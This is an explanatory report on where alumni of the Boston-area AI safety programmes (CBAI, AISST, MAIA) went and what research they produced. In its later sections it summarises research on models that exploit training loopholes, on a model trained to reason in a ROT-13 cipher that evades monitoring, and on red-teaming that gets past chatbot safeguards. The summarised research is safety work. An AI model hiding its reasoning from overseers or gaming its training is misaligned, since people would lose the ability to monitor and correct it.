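# Alumni of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups: careers, influence and evidence

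## The programmes and who counts as an alumnus

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that trains students and early-career researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment is the narrower problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. CBAI works alongside two student groups, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). All three organisations date from 2022. Together they run reading groups, a programming bootcamp and paid research fellowships, and some former participants now work at AI companies, research nonprofits and government bodies. The programmes range from a few evenings of reading to two months of full-time research, so a loose definition of "alumnus" can inflate the total more than tenfold.

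### Origins

The first of the groups was the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), which Alexander "Xander" Davies founded in spring 2022 as an undergraduate. He told The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, that he did so after he encountered arguments, through his own machine learning research, that powerful AI might endanger humanity. At the end of that summer, the group had about 15 students from Harvard and MIT, who met weekly to read papers. Over the next three months it grew into two organisations, one at each university, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the groups' organisers published at the end of the autumn. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* gives 2022 as the starting date and names no founder, which fits a group that grew out of a joint one.

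CBAI followed in December 2022. Its founders were Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Davies and a fourth person identified only as Alexandra in the founding announcement. They wanted more researchers working on AI risk and thought the Boston area lacked the offices, advanced courses and jobs to produce them. They began by supporting the two student groups and running a winter bootcamp in machine learning.

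MAIA now calls CBAI its "parent organization" and AISST its sister, although CBAI was founded after both groups. CBAI says it gives them administrative help and acts as their fiscal sponsor, receiving and holding money on their behalf. MAIA has its own executive board, and MIT recognises it as a student group. Harvard had not recognised AISST by March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) reported that a philanthropic donor was paying for the group's office and operations.

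The Harvard group changed its name between March 2023, when the Crimson still called it HAIST, and October 2023. Kim and Martinez (2023), in *AI Model Based on Harvard President Gay Allegedly Included Instructions*, used the new name but at first got it wrong; their correction gives it as the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The group probably changed its name because of a restriction on how student clubs use Harvard's name, which the college began to enforce in early 2023, as The Harvard Crimson's *Renewed Restrictions on Harvard Branding Guidelines to Affect Some Prominent Clubs* reported. Under the rule, in Harvard College's *Student Organization Name*, a new club that wants "Harvard" in its title must use either "Harvard Undergraduate" or "Harvard College" plus "Student(s)". The rule doesn't apply to clubs that leave "Harvard" out. "Harvard AI Safety Team" broke the rule, and "Harvard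 Undergraduate AI Safety Team" would have misdescribed a group that included graduate students. The group's leaders, who were hoping for official recognition, avoided both problems by dropping the university's name. This explanation is an inference from the dates and the wording, since neither Crimson article connects the rule to HAIST. Some of AISST's web pages still use the old acronym.

### Four ways in

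Most people start with an introductory fellowship, which is a reading group. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* lasts eight weeks and meets for two hours a week with a meal, and participants need to know the basics of machine learning. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* also meets for two hours a week and involves no work between meetings. Each has drawn over a hundred applicants and accepted about half, though the technical fellowship's figures may be old, because its notice advertises spring 2026 but lists no past run later than autumn 2023.

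MAIA's equivalent, AI Safety Fundamentals, also takes two hours a week for eight weeks, or sixteen hours in total, and requires no background in AI. Term-time sections have about ten participants and two facilitators, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, while summer sections meet online with about six. Anyone can apply, though MIT students get preference.

Group membership requires more and has no fixed length. AISST generally expects applicants to have finished one of its introductory fellowships and says it has "a high bar" for entry. Members attend weekly discussions of research and policy proposals and can use the office at any hour. MAIA wants applicants to have completed its introductory course or have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. The application takes about an hour, and the executive board decides case by case. Members must be in the Boston area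 but need not be at MIT.

The third route is CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network). It follows the curriculum of ARENA, a hands-on course in machine learning for safety research, and aims to teach participants to reproduce published papers in code. The only prerequisites are comfort with Python and introductory linear algebra. According to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, an events listing, CBAI scheduled a three-week session in New York for July 2026. A participant may therefore never have visited either student group's office.

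Fellows in the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) research fellowship work full-time and in person on a research project, for a stipend. For spring 2026, CBAI said that applicants would submit a general application, in some cases complete a test task or code screening set by the mentor, and then have a 15-minute interview with CBAI and another with the mentor. Accepted fellows could expect one to two hours of mentoring a week, help from in-house research managers, free housing and up to $10,000 of computing. At forty hours a week, the nine-week summer version takes about 360 hours, more than twenty times as many as an introductory fellowship.

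Both kinds of participant are called "fellows", so a reader of CVs or staff biographies can easily mistake one for the other. AISST's announcement of its summer 2025 fellowships describes them more informatively, as introductory reading groups. The title "research fellow" is also ambiguous. CBAI began to offer research fellows paid, full-time work in 2025, but the Research Fellows programme that the two student groups ran in autumn 2022 was quite different. It paired 20 students with mentors and started in late October, and the organisers admitted that most of the students did not do much research that term. One organiser, replying to a question beneath the report, guessed that six to ten projects were under way, that almost none of the students had done research before, and that the value lay mostly in building skills.

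### What the enrolment figures count

According to the autumn 2022 report, more than 230 people applied to the joint introductory fellowship, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote it. Losses were heavier at MIT, which the organisers suspected was due to the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends joining together and a local dislike of the reading-group format. They also faulted their syllabus for leaving recent interpretability research, which many participants named as their favourite part, until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left.

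Even the figure of 60 is only how many people attended a reading group on one date, not how many completed the course. Some were postdocs in mathematics and computer science who already had research careers, and others were undergraduates trying out a subject.

AISST's membership has grown since then. The Crimson reported 35 members from both universities in March 2023, with roughly 50 other students in the fellowship programme. Harvard Magazine reported about 60 members a year later, and an undated AISST page gives around 95, from the college and the graduate schools. Each figure is the group's size at one moment, so adding them together would double-count anyone who stayed for two years.

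MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) reports much larger current figures, with more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its community on Slack (a messaging platform) and 43 papers by members and alumni. It does not define "active". Joining a Slack workspace takes minutes and shows only that someone was interested once. Membership is better evidence of commitment, but members also organise events, run workshops and discuss other people's papers, so being a member does not make someone a researcher. The 43 papers are evidence of research, but they cannot be used to count researchers, because one paper can have several authors from the group and one person can contribute to several papers.

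The populations also overlap. A student who took the introductory course, joined MAIA, attended CAMBRIA and then won a CBAI fellowship would appear in four totals.

### The research fellowship cohorts

CBAI's paid fellowship gives the cleanest starting point for counting researchers, because everyone in it does a research project. Three cohorts have published terms.

| Cohort | Dates | Places advertised | Stipend |
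|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | about two months | up to 15 | $8,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 2 February to 10 April | up to 15 | $8,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 8 June to 10 August | 30 | $10,000 |

The last row comes from third parties. Ogar (2026) gives the dates in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, and AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* gives the stipend and the 30 places. A cohort of 30 is consistent with the job advertisement *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, in which the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative promised to double the fellowship's size during 2026.

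If CBAI filled every place, about 60 people had held the fellowship by August 2026. This is an upper estimate, because the three figures behind it come from calls for applications and an events listing, not headcounts. About half of the first cohort received funding to continue for one to four more months. That cohort had at most 15 people, so at most seven or eight stayed longer, and they are already included in the total.

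The same job advertisement mentioned an autumn cycle. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Program Lead, AIxBio* was an advertisement for someone to start a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity. Both are statements of intent, and neither should be counted until it has fellows.

### Who is an alumnus

In this report, an alumnus is a former member of AISST (including when it was called HAIST) or MAIA, or a former CBAI research fellow. People who took only an introductory fellowship are counted separately, as are those who attended only CAMBRIA. The main count therefore omits people whose careers may have been changed by sixteen hours of introductory reading. But more than half of an introductory class can drop out within a term, so including everyone who enrolled would fill the list with people who tried the subject and left it.

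A student who came to one reading group is therefore not an alumnus, whatever job they hold now. If the same student had completed the course and then joined the AI safety group, they would be an alumnus because of their membership.

A MAIA member from another university counts as an alumnus of MAIA, not of MIT. Membership across universities is common and goes back to the beginning of the groups. In March 2023 the Crimson quoted Stephen Casper as a member of the Harvard group while he was a graduate student at MIT. Sorting people by the university on their degree would put some under the wrong group and miss others.

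Founders are harder to classify. Davies led HAIST, so he belongs on a list of its alumni. But he was already doing machine learning research and worrying about its risks before the group existed, and he told the Crimson that he was trying to build the community "I wish I'd had" when he first became interested. The group did not introduce him to the subject, so an estimate of its effect on careers should treat him differently from a first-year student who joined knowing nothing about AI safety. Founding or working for CBAI does not make someone an alumnus, because staff are not fellows.

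Samuel Marks is the hardest case for the definition. In autumn 2022 he organised the introductory fellowship in which those 130 people enrolled. It used a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, which the organisers extended from seven weekly meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours so that participants could do the reading during meetings. Marks was later a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, and then joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a table of alumni sorted by employer, he would look like a participant who went on to a leading AI company.

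Marks ran the course rather than taking it. Organising a student group's main programme is reasonable grounds for treating him as a former member, so he stays on the list, but his job at Anthropic counts as a placement only in the sense that it came afterwards. It is weak evidence that the reading groups turn beginners into researchers, because he was teaching. His time at Northeastern has no bearing on whether he is an alumnus. Researchers there also mentor CBAI's fellows, according to the listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, but mentoring or advising CBAI does not by itself make someone an alumnus.

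## Where former members and fellows went

Both student groups advertise their alumni's employers without naming the alumni or saying how many work at each. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) says its members and alumni have gone on to the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI, the independent organisations METR, the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It says others work in policy, government and non-technical jobs. The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) shows employers' logos on its home page, with separate headings for organisations its members have "worked with" and for full-time employment, and notes that a logo does not imply current affiliation. One person who held a job for six months would be enough to put an organisation on either list. MAIA's list also covers current members,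 so some of the jobs may be internships.

Learning more requires checking people individually. Apart from Samuel Marks and Xander Davies, who led the early groups, the eight members below are the best documented.

| Member | Role in the group | Destination | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Wu | AISST director | OpenAI | Staff job |
| Naomi Bashkansky | AISST director of technical programs | OpenAI, then Conduit | Staff jobs |
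| Nikola Jurković | AISST deputy director | METR | Internship, then staff job |
| Benjamin Edelman | AISST member | CAISI | Fellowship, then agent security lead |
| Luke Bailey | AISST member | Stanford University | Doctorate |
| Carson Ezell | AISST policy research lead | ERA | Training fellowship |
| Misha Gerovitch | MAIA co-leader | ERA | Training fellowship |
| Kaivu Hariharan | MAIA strategy director | ERA | Training fellowship |

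Only OpenAI and ERA, a fellowship programme based in Cambridge, England, have more than one named former member or fellow. METR, CAISI and Stanford have one named person each. The only evidence that alumni went to Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project is MAIA's own statement.

Six of the eight helped to run their group, but this may reflect what people put in their biographies more than who enters the field. People who directed a student group tend to mention it, while those who attended weekly discussions for a year usually don't. Even leaders sometimes leave it out. Jurković's staff biography at METR lists his Harvard degree but no student group. The table therefore probably misses ordinary members who now work in the field.

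It also leans heavily towards Harvard. All five people with a job or a doctoral place come from the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), although MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) reports a much larger membership. One reason is that AISST has published more about its people. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) names members and describes their recent work, often giving their class year and next position. MAIA lists six employers without naming the members who went to them. The two groups began as one and still hold joint retreats every semester, so an outsider cannot tell whether the METR employee MAIA refers to is Jurković or somebody else.

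The 2024 account also names sixteen members and gives the academic position of fifteen. Nine were undergraduates at Harvard College or had graduated that year, and six had a doctorate or were working towards one. AISST acknowledges that "Many come to AISST equipped to contribute", while others learn through its courses and meetings. So a good job after AISST can follow either from learning the subject there or from years of research training elsewhere.

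### Frontier labs

OpenAI is the best-documented employer. A single page from MATS, the research training programme, lists Wu as an alignment researcher on OpenAI's technical staff and a former director of AISST. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Harvard.

Harvard Magazine describes in unusual detail how Wu chose a career in AI safety. In 2023 he told Bashkansky that he couldn't see himself leaving his current path, which probably led to academia. She replied that he was one of the few people able to make a difference and had a duty to do so, even if academia would be more comfortable. By the following spring he was running AISST and planning a career in AI safety. This is Wu's own recollection, given for a flattering profile of Bashkansky, and it doesn't prove that the conversation changed his mind. But it does describe someone changing his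 plans after joining the group, which neither list of employers shows.

Bashkansky was a third-year undergraduate studying computer science when the magazine interviewed her. She helped run AISST's introductory technical reading group and taught a weekend machine learning course for members with less technical training. She had also worked with a Harvard professor and a graduate student on research into how chatbots drift from their instructions.

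Bashkansky later spent 18 months on OpenAI's safety and alignment team, according to CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. She then left to become a founding researcher at Conduit, a start-up developing brain-computer interfaces that turn thoughts into text. She presents the technology as a way for AI to empower people instead of replacing them, which could count as AI safety under a broad definition, but most people would not call a new way of communicating with machines safety research. Because of her time at OpenAI, a list of places where members "have gone on" to work would still include it, even though she has left.

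According to the same 2024 account, a third AISST member, a Harvard doctoral student, was on leave to work at OpenAI. Marks, who ran the early introductory fellowship, is the person named as having gone to Anthropic. MAIA's list does not include Google DeepMind. DeepMind researchers are among the mentors the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) advertises for its fellowship, but they took part as mentors rather than fellows.

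### Government institutes

Edelman is the only named member at CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He finished a doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 2024, and AISST then said he was about to join the US AI Safety Institute as a fellow of TechCongress, which places technologists in government. NIST's *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024), last updated in December 2025, gives his title as Agent Security Lead. NIST tags federal employees "Fed", so the fellowship seems to have become a regular government job.

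Edelman's team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make a system misbehave. His post is senior, and it is the strongest government placement either student group can claim. But he is a poor example of a beginner's progress, because he had learned to do research in a doctoral programme. TechCongress' *Ben Edelman* says his earlier papers on how AI models learn had won spotlight status at major deep learning conferences. AISST may still have steered him towards safety or towards government.

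The main link to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is Davies, who later went to work there. MAIA's list does not include the institute. CBAI names it as one of the places its mentors come from, but, as with Google DeepMind, that is not evidence that alumni work there.

### Independent research and evaluation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do without human help. Jurković interned there in summer 2024, while deputy director of AISST, and worked on tests of general autonomous capabilities in frontier models. METR's page *Nikola Jurkovic* now lists him as a member of technical staff, a title AI organisations use for both researchers and engineers. He runs evaluations, studies how AI could cause serious harm and forecasts its development.

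He has the clearest student-to-researcher path in the table because each stage is visible. He was an undergraduate organiser, then an intern at METR, then an employee there. The internship gave METR a summer to judge his work before hiring him, which a weekly reading group could not have offered.

MAIA also names Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Both are small organisations, so a single hire matters more there than at OpenAI. MAIA's page also lists Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, but as a recent guest speaker rather than an alumnus. Only CBAI mentions Goodfire, an interpretability company, when describing its own fellows.

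### Doctoral programmes

Neither MAIA's list nor AISST's heading on full-time employment covers further study, so doctoral students are hard to find except by name. The clearest case is Bailey, who graduated from Harvard in 2024 and started a computer science doctorate at Stanford. He still calls himself a first-year student in *Luke Bailey*, but that is probably out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Luke Bailey* puts him in the 2024 class of the doctoral fellowship that helps fund him, which would make him a third-year student by late 2026. He works on making AI models more robust.

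Bailey, too, did research outside AISST as an undergraduate, in a Harvard machine learning lab and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California. Doctoral admissions committees give such experience a lot of weight.

Many members also start a doctorate before they join. Four of the sixteen people in AISST's 2024 account were studying for doctorates or had just finished them, three at Harvard and one at the University of Michigan. A count of AISST members with doctorates would include people who joined partway through theirs, but only those who were members before they started, like Bailey, are placements.

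### MATS and other training

Wu, the one person named with a link to MATS, is a mentor there in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. His listed interests include scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly), monitoring and deception by AI models. A few years after leading weekly meetings for students, he supervises people who are trying to enter the field. His profile doesn't show how many AISST or MAIA members have trained at MATS. Finding out would require matching the programme's alumni against the two groups' membership lists. Without that comparison, the absence of a MATS trainee from the table is not evidence that there are few.

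ERA is better documented. Its *Our Fellows* lists 28 people, three of whom held a post in one of the Boston-area groups. Ezell, who led AISST's policy research, worked on how to assess the risks of deploying AI agents. Gerovitch, a co-leader of MAIA, studied how to secure AI data centres against attacks by states. Hariharan, who was MAIA's strategy director, worked on contamination, where a model's training data in effect includes the answers to a test.

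Three of 28 fellows is a high share for two student groups in one city, given that the others came from universities in several countries. The count excludes a fourth fellow who was studying at Harvard, because her entry mentions no link with AISST. All three were already leaders when they took part, and Hariharan had already published or worked on several kinds of technical research. Ezell was still an undergraduate, and Gerovitch and Hariharan were about to start master's degrees at MIT. A fellowship at that stage is training, so it doesn't show what job each of them took later.

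Student research is even weaker evidence of a placement, because students can co-author papers without being hired. AISST credits Rowan Wang, Chloe Loughridge and Oam Patel with contributions to papers in 2024, when all three were undergraduates or new graduates. Wang was not due to graduate until 2027.

### Policy and grantmaking

MAIA mentions policy and government in a single sentence that names no employers. AISST reports that at least five of its members published work on AI governance in summer 2024, and that "many more" held governance roles that do not focus on publications.

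This could make policy careers look rarer than they are, because technical researchers publish papers under their own names, while someone who drafts memos for a legislator may leave no public record. Two people in the table had policy roles in their groups: Ezell at AISST, and Gerovitch, who helped to lead MAIA's policy programmes. The documented post for each is a training fellowship. Edelman works for the government, but on a technical problem. MAIA does not mention grantmaking, and none of the eight has a documented job in it.

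### Staying with the programmes

Some people go on to work for the programmes themselves. Claudio Mayrink Verdun was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's engineering school when AISST named him as a member in 2024. In *mentorship*, he lists three overlapping roles: research manager at CBAI, technical development lead at AISST, and mentor and instructor at MAIA, where he teaches the ARENA machine learning course.

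Research management is a real job in AI safety. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a job advertisement, offered $100,000 to $145,000 a year. About 70 per cent of the work is helping fellows with their projects through regular meetings, feedback and debugging, and the rest is running and improving the programme. The fellows and their mentors choose the research questions. But anyone who counts such jobs as successful placements should list them separately, because a training programme can raise that number by hiring its own members. Verdun was in any case an established researcher, with published work on medical imaging as well as AI.

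### CBAI's research fellows

CBAI's paid research fellows are a separate population, and the only evidence about them comes from CBAI. It has described the outcomes of its first cohort, from summer 2025, at least twice. In its call for spring 2026 applicants, CBAI said that members of the cohort had joined Goodfire and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and had "established their own research group". In its advertisement for research managers, CBAI said that some fellows had joined Goodfire and Redwood Research, but did not mention Constellation or the new group.

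Both versions could be true. Different fellows may have gone to Constellation and to Redwood, and CBAI may have picked different examples for different readers. One person could also account for both names, because Redwood set up Constellation as a shared office. Or a fellow may have moved from one to the other, since the call for applicants had a December deadline and the advertisement was for a job starting the following May. Constellation also runs fellowships, so a person who "joined" it may have entered another training programme rather than taken a job.

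The statements would be true if only one person had joined Goodfire and one had joined either Constellation or Redwood, in addition to whoever founded the research group. If three different fellows took posts at the three organisations, that would be a fifth of a full cohort of 15 within a year, a good result for a two-month programme. The true figure could be higher, since CBAI gives no totals. The fellows who received extension funding can't be added to those who found jobs, because an extension pays for more of the same research and a fellow could easily have had one before getting a job.

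CBAI's list of achievements also mixes careers with publications and presentations. The call for applicants says that fellows have "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR", which refers to papers accepted at two machine learning conferences, not admission to an institution. The job advertisement is more precise and mentions a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretability. Workshops are generally easier to get into than the main conference. Some fellows also presented reports to policymakers in Washington, which is useful experience but not a policy job.

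Both statements come from recruitment notices, one for fellows and one for staff, and CBAI had an incentive to choose its best examples. In the staff notice, CBAI tells applicants that their success will depend on what fellows achieve, including "positions at top labs". Fellows who went back to a degree course, took an ordinary software job or were still looking for work would not appear in either notice.

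The statements cover only the first cohort. The spring 2026 fellowship ended in April and the summer one in August, so many of those fellows will have had only a few months to find a position. Some will have returned to university in the autumn. CBAI could answer most of these questions by publishing, for each cohort, the number of fellows who finished and how many were in research jobs, further training or study a year later.

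## What alumni have influenced

Alumni of the Boston-area programmes have published research, built a team inside a government institute and provided a model for student groups at other universities. The research is the easiest to check, because papers name their authors. But although a good paper is evidence of its authors' ability, it often provides little evidence about the reading group or fellowship they attended.

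### Research by AISST members

The fullest public list of members' work comes from the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). After the summer of 2024, it announced that its members had released more than 24 technical papers and governance works since 1 June.

Rowan Wang, who had just finished the first year at Harvard, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers". Wang and the other researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3-8B, so that if internal activity associated with harmful text arose as the model started to answer, the rest of the answer would be harmless. Many defences against misuse try to recognise harmful requests, but a defence of this kind should cope better with unfamiliar phrasing because it doesn't depend on the wording. According to AISST, the paper had already led to several other projects. Wang worked on one of them, which aimed to build safeguards that survive when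 someone retrains a model to remove them.

Carson Ezell was a first author of "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits". Developers usually let outside auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The paper argues that nobody can establish a system's safety that way, and that auditors also need access to the model's weights, its internal activity and information about its training. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so its influence would have to show up in the rules for audits or in the access developers give auditors. AISST gives no example of either.

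The third paper examined whether a chatbot forms a picture of its user. Oam Patel, who had organised the student groups' Research Fellows programme in 2022, contributed to it. The researchers found that models internally represent a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they changed the representation to low socioeconomic status without changing the input, the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights, which shows that the representation affects the answers.

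All three are relevant to AI safety, and a student did part of the work on each. The total of 24 is much less informative. AISST's account describes 25 works if you include METR's article on the project Nikola Jurković worked on as an intern.

| Members involved | Works |
|---|---|
| Samuel Marks, Claudio Mayrink Verdun or both | 9 |
| Other members with a doctorate or studying for one | 5 |
| Undergraduates and 2024 graduates | 11 |

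Three of Verdun's papers are about measuring uncertainty in machine learning, mainly for MRI scans. One won the best student paper award at a leading signal processing conference, but it has nothing to do with the catastrophic risks from AI that AISST says it exists to reduce. A fourth paper proposes a way to make image search results represent different groups of people more fairly, which could count as AI safety only under a very broad definition.

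Marks's five papers are close to AISST's subject, but he wrote them with researchers from other institutions after moving to Anthropic. One of them, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", found that training a model in simple settings where it can exploit loopholes makes it more likely to do so in complex ones. Another introduced NNsight, a software package for studying the inside of neural networks. AISST can fairly call these publications by a member, but calling them the output of a Harvard student group would be an exaggeration.

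The 11 works by undergraduates and new graduates are the best guide to what the group's students could do. The students led six of these works and contributed to the other five in larger teams or for another organisation. Of the six, three were on audits or regulation, two tested AI systems' abilities, and one was a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI. In that survey, by Gabriel Wu and Jurković, 40 per cent of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

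Releasing six student-led works in one summer is still impressive for a club. But AISST counted what came out that summer, and papers presented at summer conferences go to reviewers months earlier, so the dates are a little misleading about when the work was done. The list also doesn't separate research that began in AISST's office from research that members did in university laboratories or on internships.

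### MAIA's 43 papers

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) doesn't list the 43 papers it reports, so nobody outside the group can sort them the same way. The total could include work on medical imaging, or papers that an alumnus wrote at an AI company years after leaving the group. Some of the authors may have been researchers before they joined.

A few prolific people can greatly affect a total of this size. Someone who published as much as Marks did in the summer of 2024 would account for more than a tenth of it. The same paper could also count toward both groups' totals, because Verdun has roles at both.

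AISST's 25 works and MAIA's 43 don't show which group was more productive. AISST's came out in a few months, while MAIA's may cover four years, but MAIA may have left out policy reports, surveys and papers on other subjects, all of which AISST included. A list of titles, with a note of which authors were members at the time, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### Papers by CBAI's fellows

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) has a much clearer link to a programme. Ching Fang was one of CBAI's first research fellows, and according to a footnote in the paper, Fang did the work as a CBAI fellow.

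Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for problems. This check would stop working if a model began to reason in a code. Fang and Marks studied whether someone without the key could still recover the reasoning from the model's internal activity.

The researchers first had to train a model to reason in cipher, because the openly available models they tried couldn't do so on request. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 85,500 examples with answers in ordinary English but reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They then gave the model 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California.

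Fang and Marks mainly used the logit lens, which uses a model's activity partway through its layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the middle-to-late layers, the lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in coded form. They collected these words, had a small language model turn them into readable paragraphs, and had a larger one grade the result against the true reasoning. The reconstructions were substantially accurate, especially when the researchers kept only the words that the lens showed with high confidence.

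The result is encouraging, but ROT-13 is a very simple code. Fang and Marks point out that their light form of training may have left the original model's English largely intact. If a model developed its own code through reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for good answers, that code might be less like English.

This is the NeurIPS workshop spotlight paper that CBAI mentions when it recruits staff. It is better evidence about the programme than anything on AISST's list, because the authors themselves connect the research with the fellowship. Fang already had a doctorate in neuroscience and was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, so the paper doesn't show that CBAI turned a beginner into a researcher. CBAI seems to have helped an experienced scientist move into AI safety, which is a useful thing for a two-month programme to do.

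CBAI also advertises ICLR papers, which are harder to assess. It mentioned them to applicants in late 2025 without giving titles. ICLR usually announces its decisions in January, so CBAI may have meant papers that fellows wrote before they arrived. Fang, for example, had presented a paper at ICLR in 2024.

According to MIT FutureTech's page on her, CBAI research fellow Catherine Simons has a first degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and previously researched free expression at PEN America, a writers' organisation. She is studying for a master's degree in computing and contributing to a review of ways to reduce AI risks and of how organisations respond to those risks. Someone from outside science probably has more to gain from a fellowship than Fang did, but contributing to a review is a more modest result than leading a paper.

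### Xander Davies and the UK AI Security Institute

Of the alumni, Xander Davies has the best claim to have shaped an institution. After founding HAIST, he joined the founding team of UK AISI at 22 or 23. The British government announced the institute in November 2023. He founded and led its team for testing safeguards, according to *Xander Davies*, his profile at OATML, the Oxford research group where he is also a doctoral student. He now leads the institute's red teaming group, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*.

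Davies's red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses in AI systems before real attackers do. It tries to get the systems to give help that their developers trained them to refuse, for instance with biological weapons or hacking, and then tells the companies what it found. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies said companies try to fix the problems and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us."

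UK AISI gives the government a way to check AI companies without relying on their word. It also works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats. According to The New York Times, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

But the institute has no regulatory power, so it can't make anyone close those gaps. Its researchers also don't learn how companies train their leading models, which is information that Ezell's paper said auditors need. Because the institute keeps much of its research private, outsiders can't tell how often a finding from Davies's team has led to a lasting improvement.

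Davies's contribution to the institute is the team he started. The institute itself would exist without him. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. His contribution could still matter a good deal, because the institute struggles to recruit. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Davies chose it over a technology job in San Francisco.

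Running HAIST may have taught Davies how to build an organisation. In its first year he recruited other organisers, helped to run the introductory course and wrote most of the group's publicity. In the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a fellow organiser praised his judgement in building both groups and advised a newcomer from another university to call him. About a year later he was starting a team inside a new government body. Only a few people at a time can get that kind of practice in a student group, so his career is weak evidence of what an ordinary member gains from joining.

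Davies still publishes with people from the Boston groups. OATML lists a paper he wrote with Stephen Casper, the MIT student who was a HAIST member in 2023, on making models safer by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. Davies and Benjamin Edelman, the former AISST member at CAISI, are also co-authors on a paper about the security of AI agents, but it has 31 authors, so they may have had little to do with each other. The paper with Casper has ten, so direct collaboration is more likely, though he and Davies could easily have met through their research rather than through the groups.

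### A model for other universities

Almost from the start, the organisers of HAIST and MAIA wanted other universities to learn from them. They wrote their 2022 update partly for other AI safety groups, and they planned to share their technical and policy courses. They recommended advertising AI safety as an interesting technical problem first and a moral cause second.

An organiser who had just helped to start a group at the University of Southern California (USC) asked whether students without experienced mentors should try to run research projects. A Boston organiser advised against it and suggested teaching machine learning instead, because badly supervised projects can frustrate students and put them off the subject. The USC organiser in turn recommended a more practical course with coding assignments, and the Boston organiser admitted they should have considered one. A reader from Stanford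 questioned the size of the reading groups and retreats, then said that Stanford would try to repeat some of the Boston groups' success.

Few groups could have copied the whole model. More than a dozen people each spent over ten hours a week on it, HAIST had its own office, and almost everyone who led a reading group had done research on the group's topic. Another university teaching similar material may have taken it directly from Richard Ngo's curriculum, which was already public.

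CBAI later received money to train organisers directly. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $38,220 for a multi-day workshop for people who run university AI groups. It recommended another $66,950 in December 2023 and $78,000 in 2024, for a total of about $183,000. Open Philanthropy presumably thought the training was worthwhile, since it funded it three times with a larger sum each time, but the grant notices don't record who attended or whether their groups did anything differently afterwards.

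By July 2026, MAIA and AISST had a strong reputation among other organisers. A team that looks for students to start new AI safety groups named them, along with a third group, BASIS, among the field's strongest sources of talent. The team's members knew the work because they had founded or run groups at other universities. They also had a reason to be generous, since successful examples help them persuade students that starting a group is worth the effort. Kairos, an organisation that supports university groups, funds the team. The team gave no figures for how many people MAIA or AISST had sent into the field.

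Their praise is better evidence that organisers see the two groups as models than that the groups produce many researchers. The same team found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and listed USC among those without one. Either the team overlooked the USC group, whose organiser had asked people in Boston for advice in 2022, or that group had closed.

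## How many researchers, and how much credit the programmes deserve

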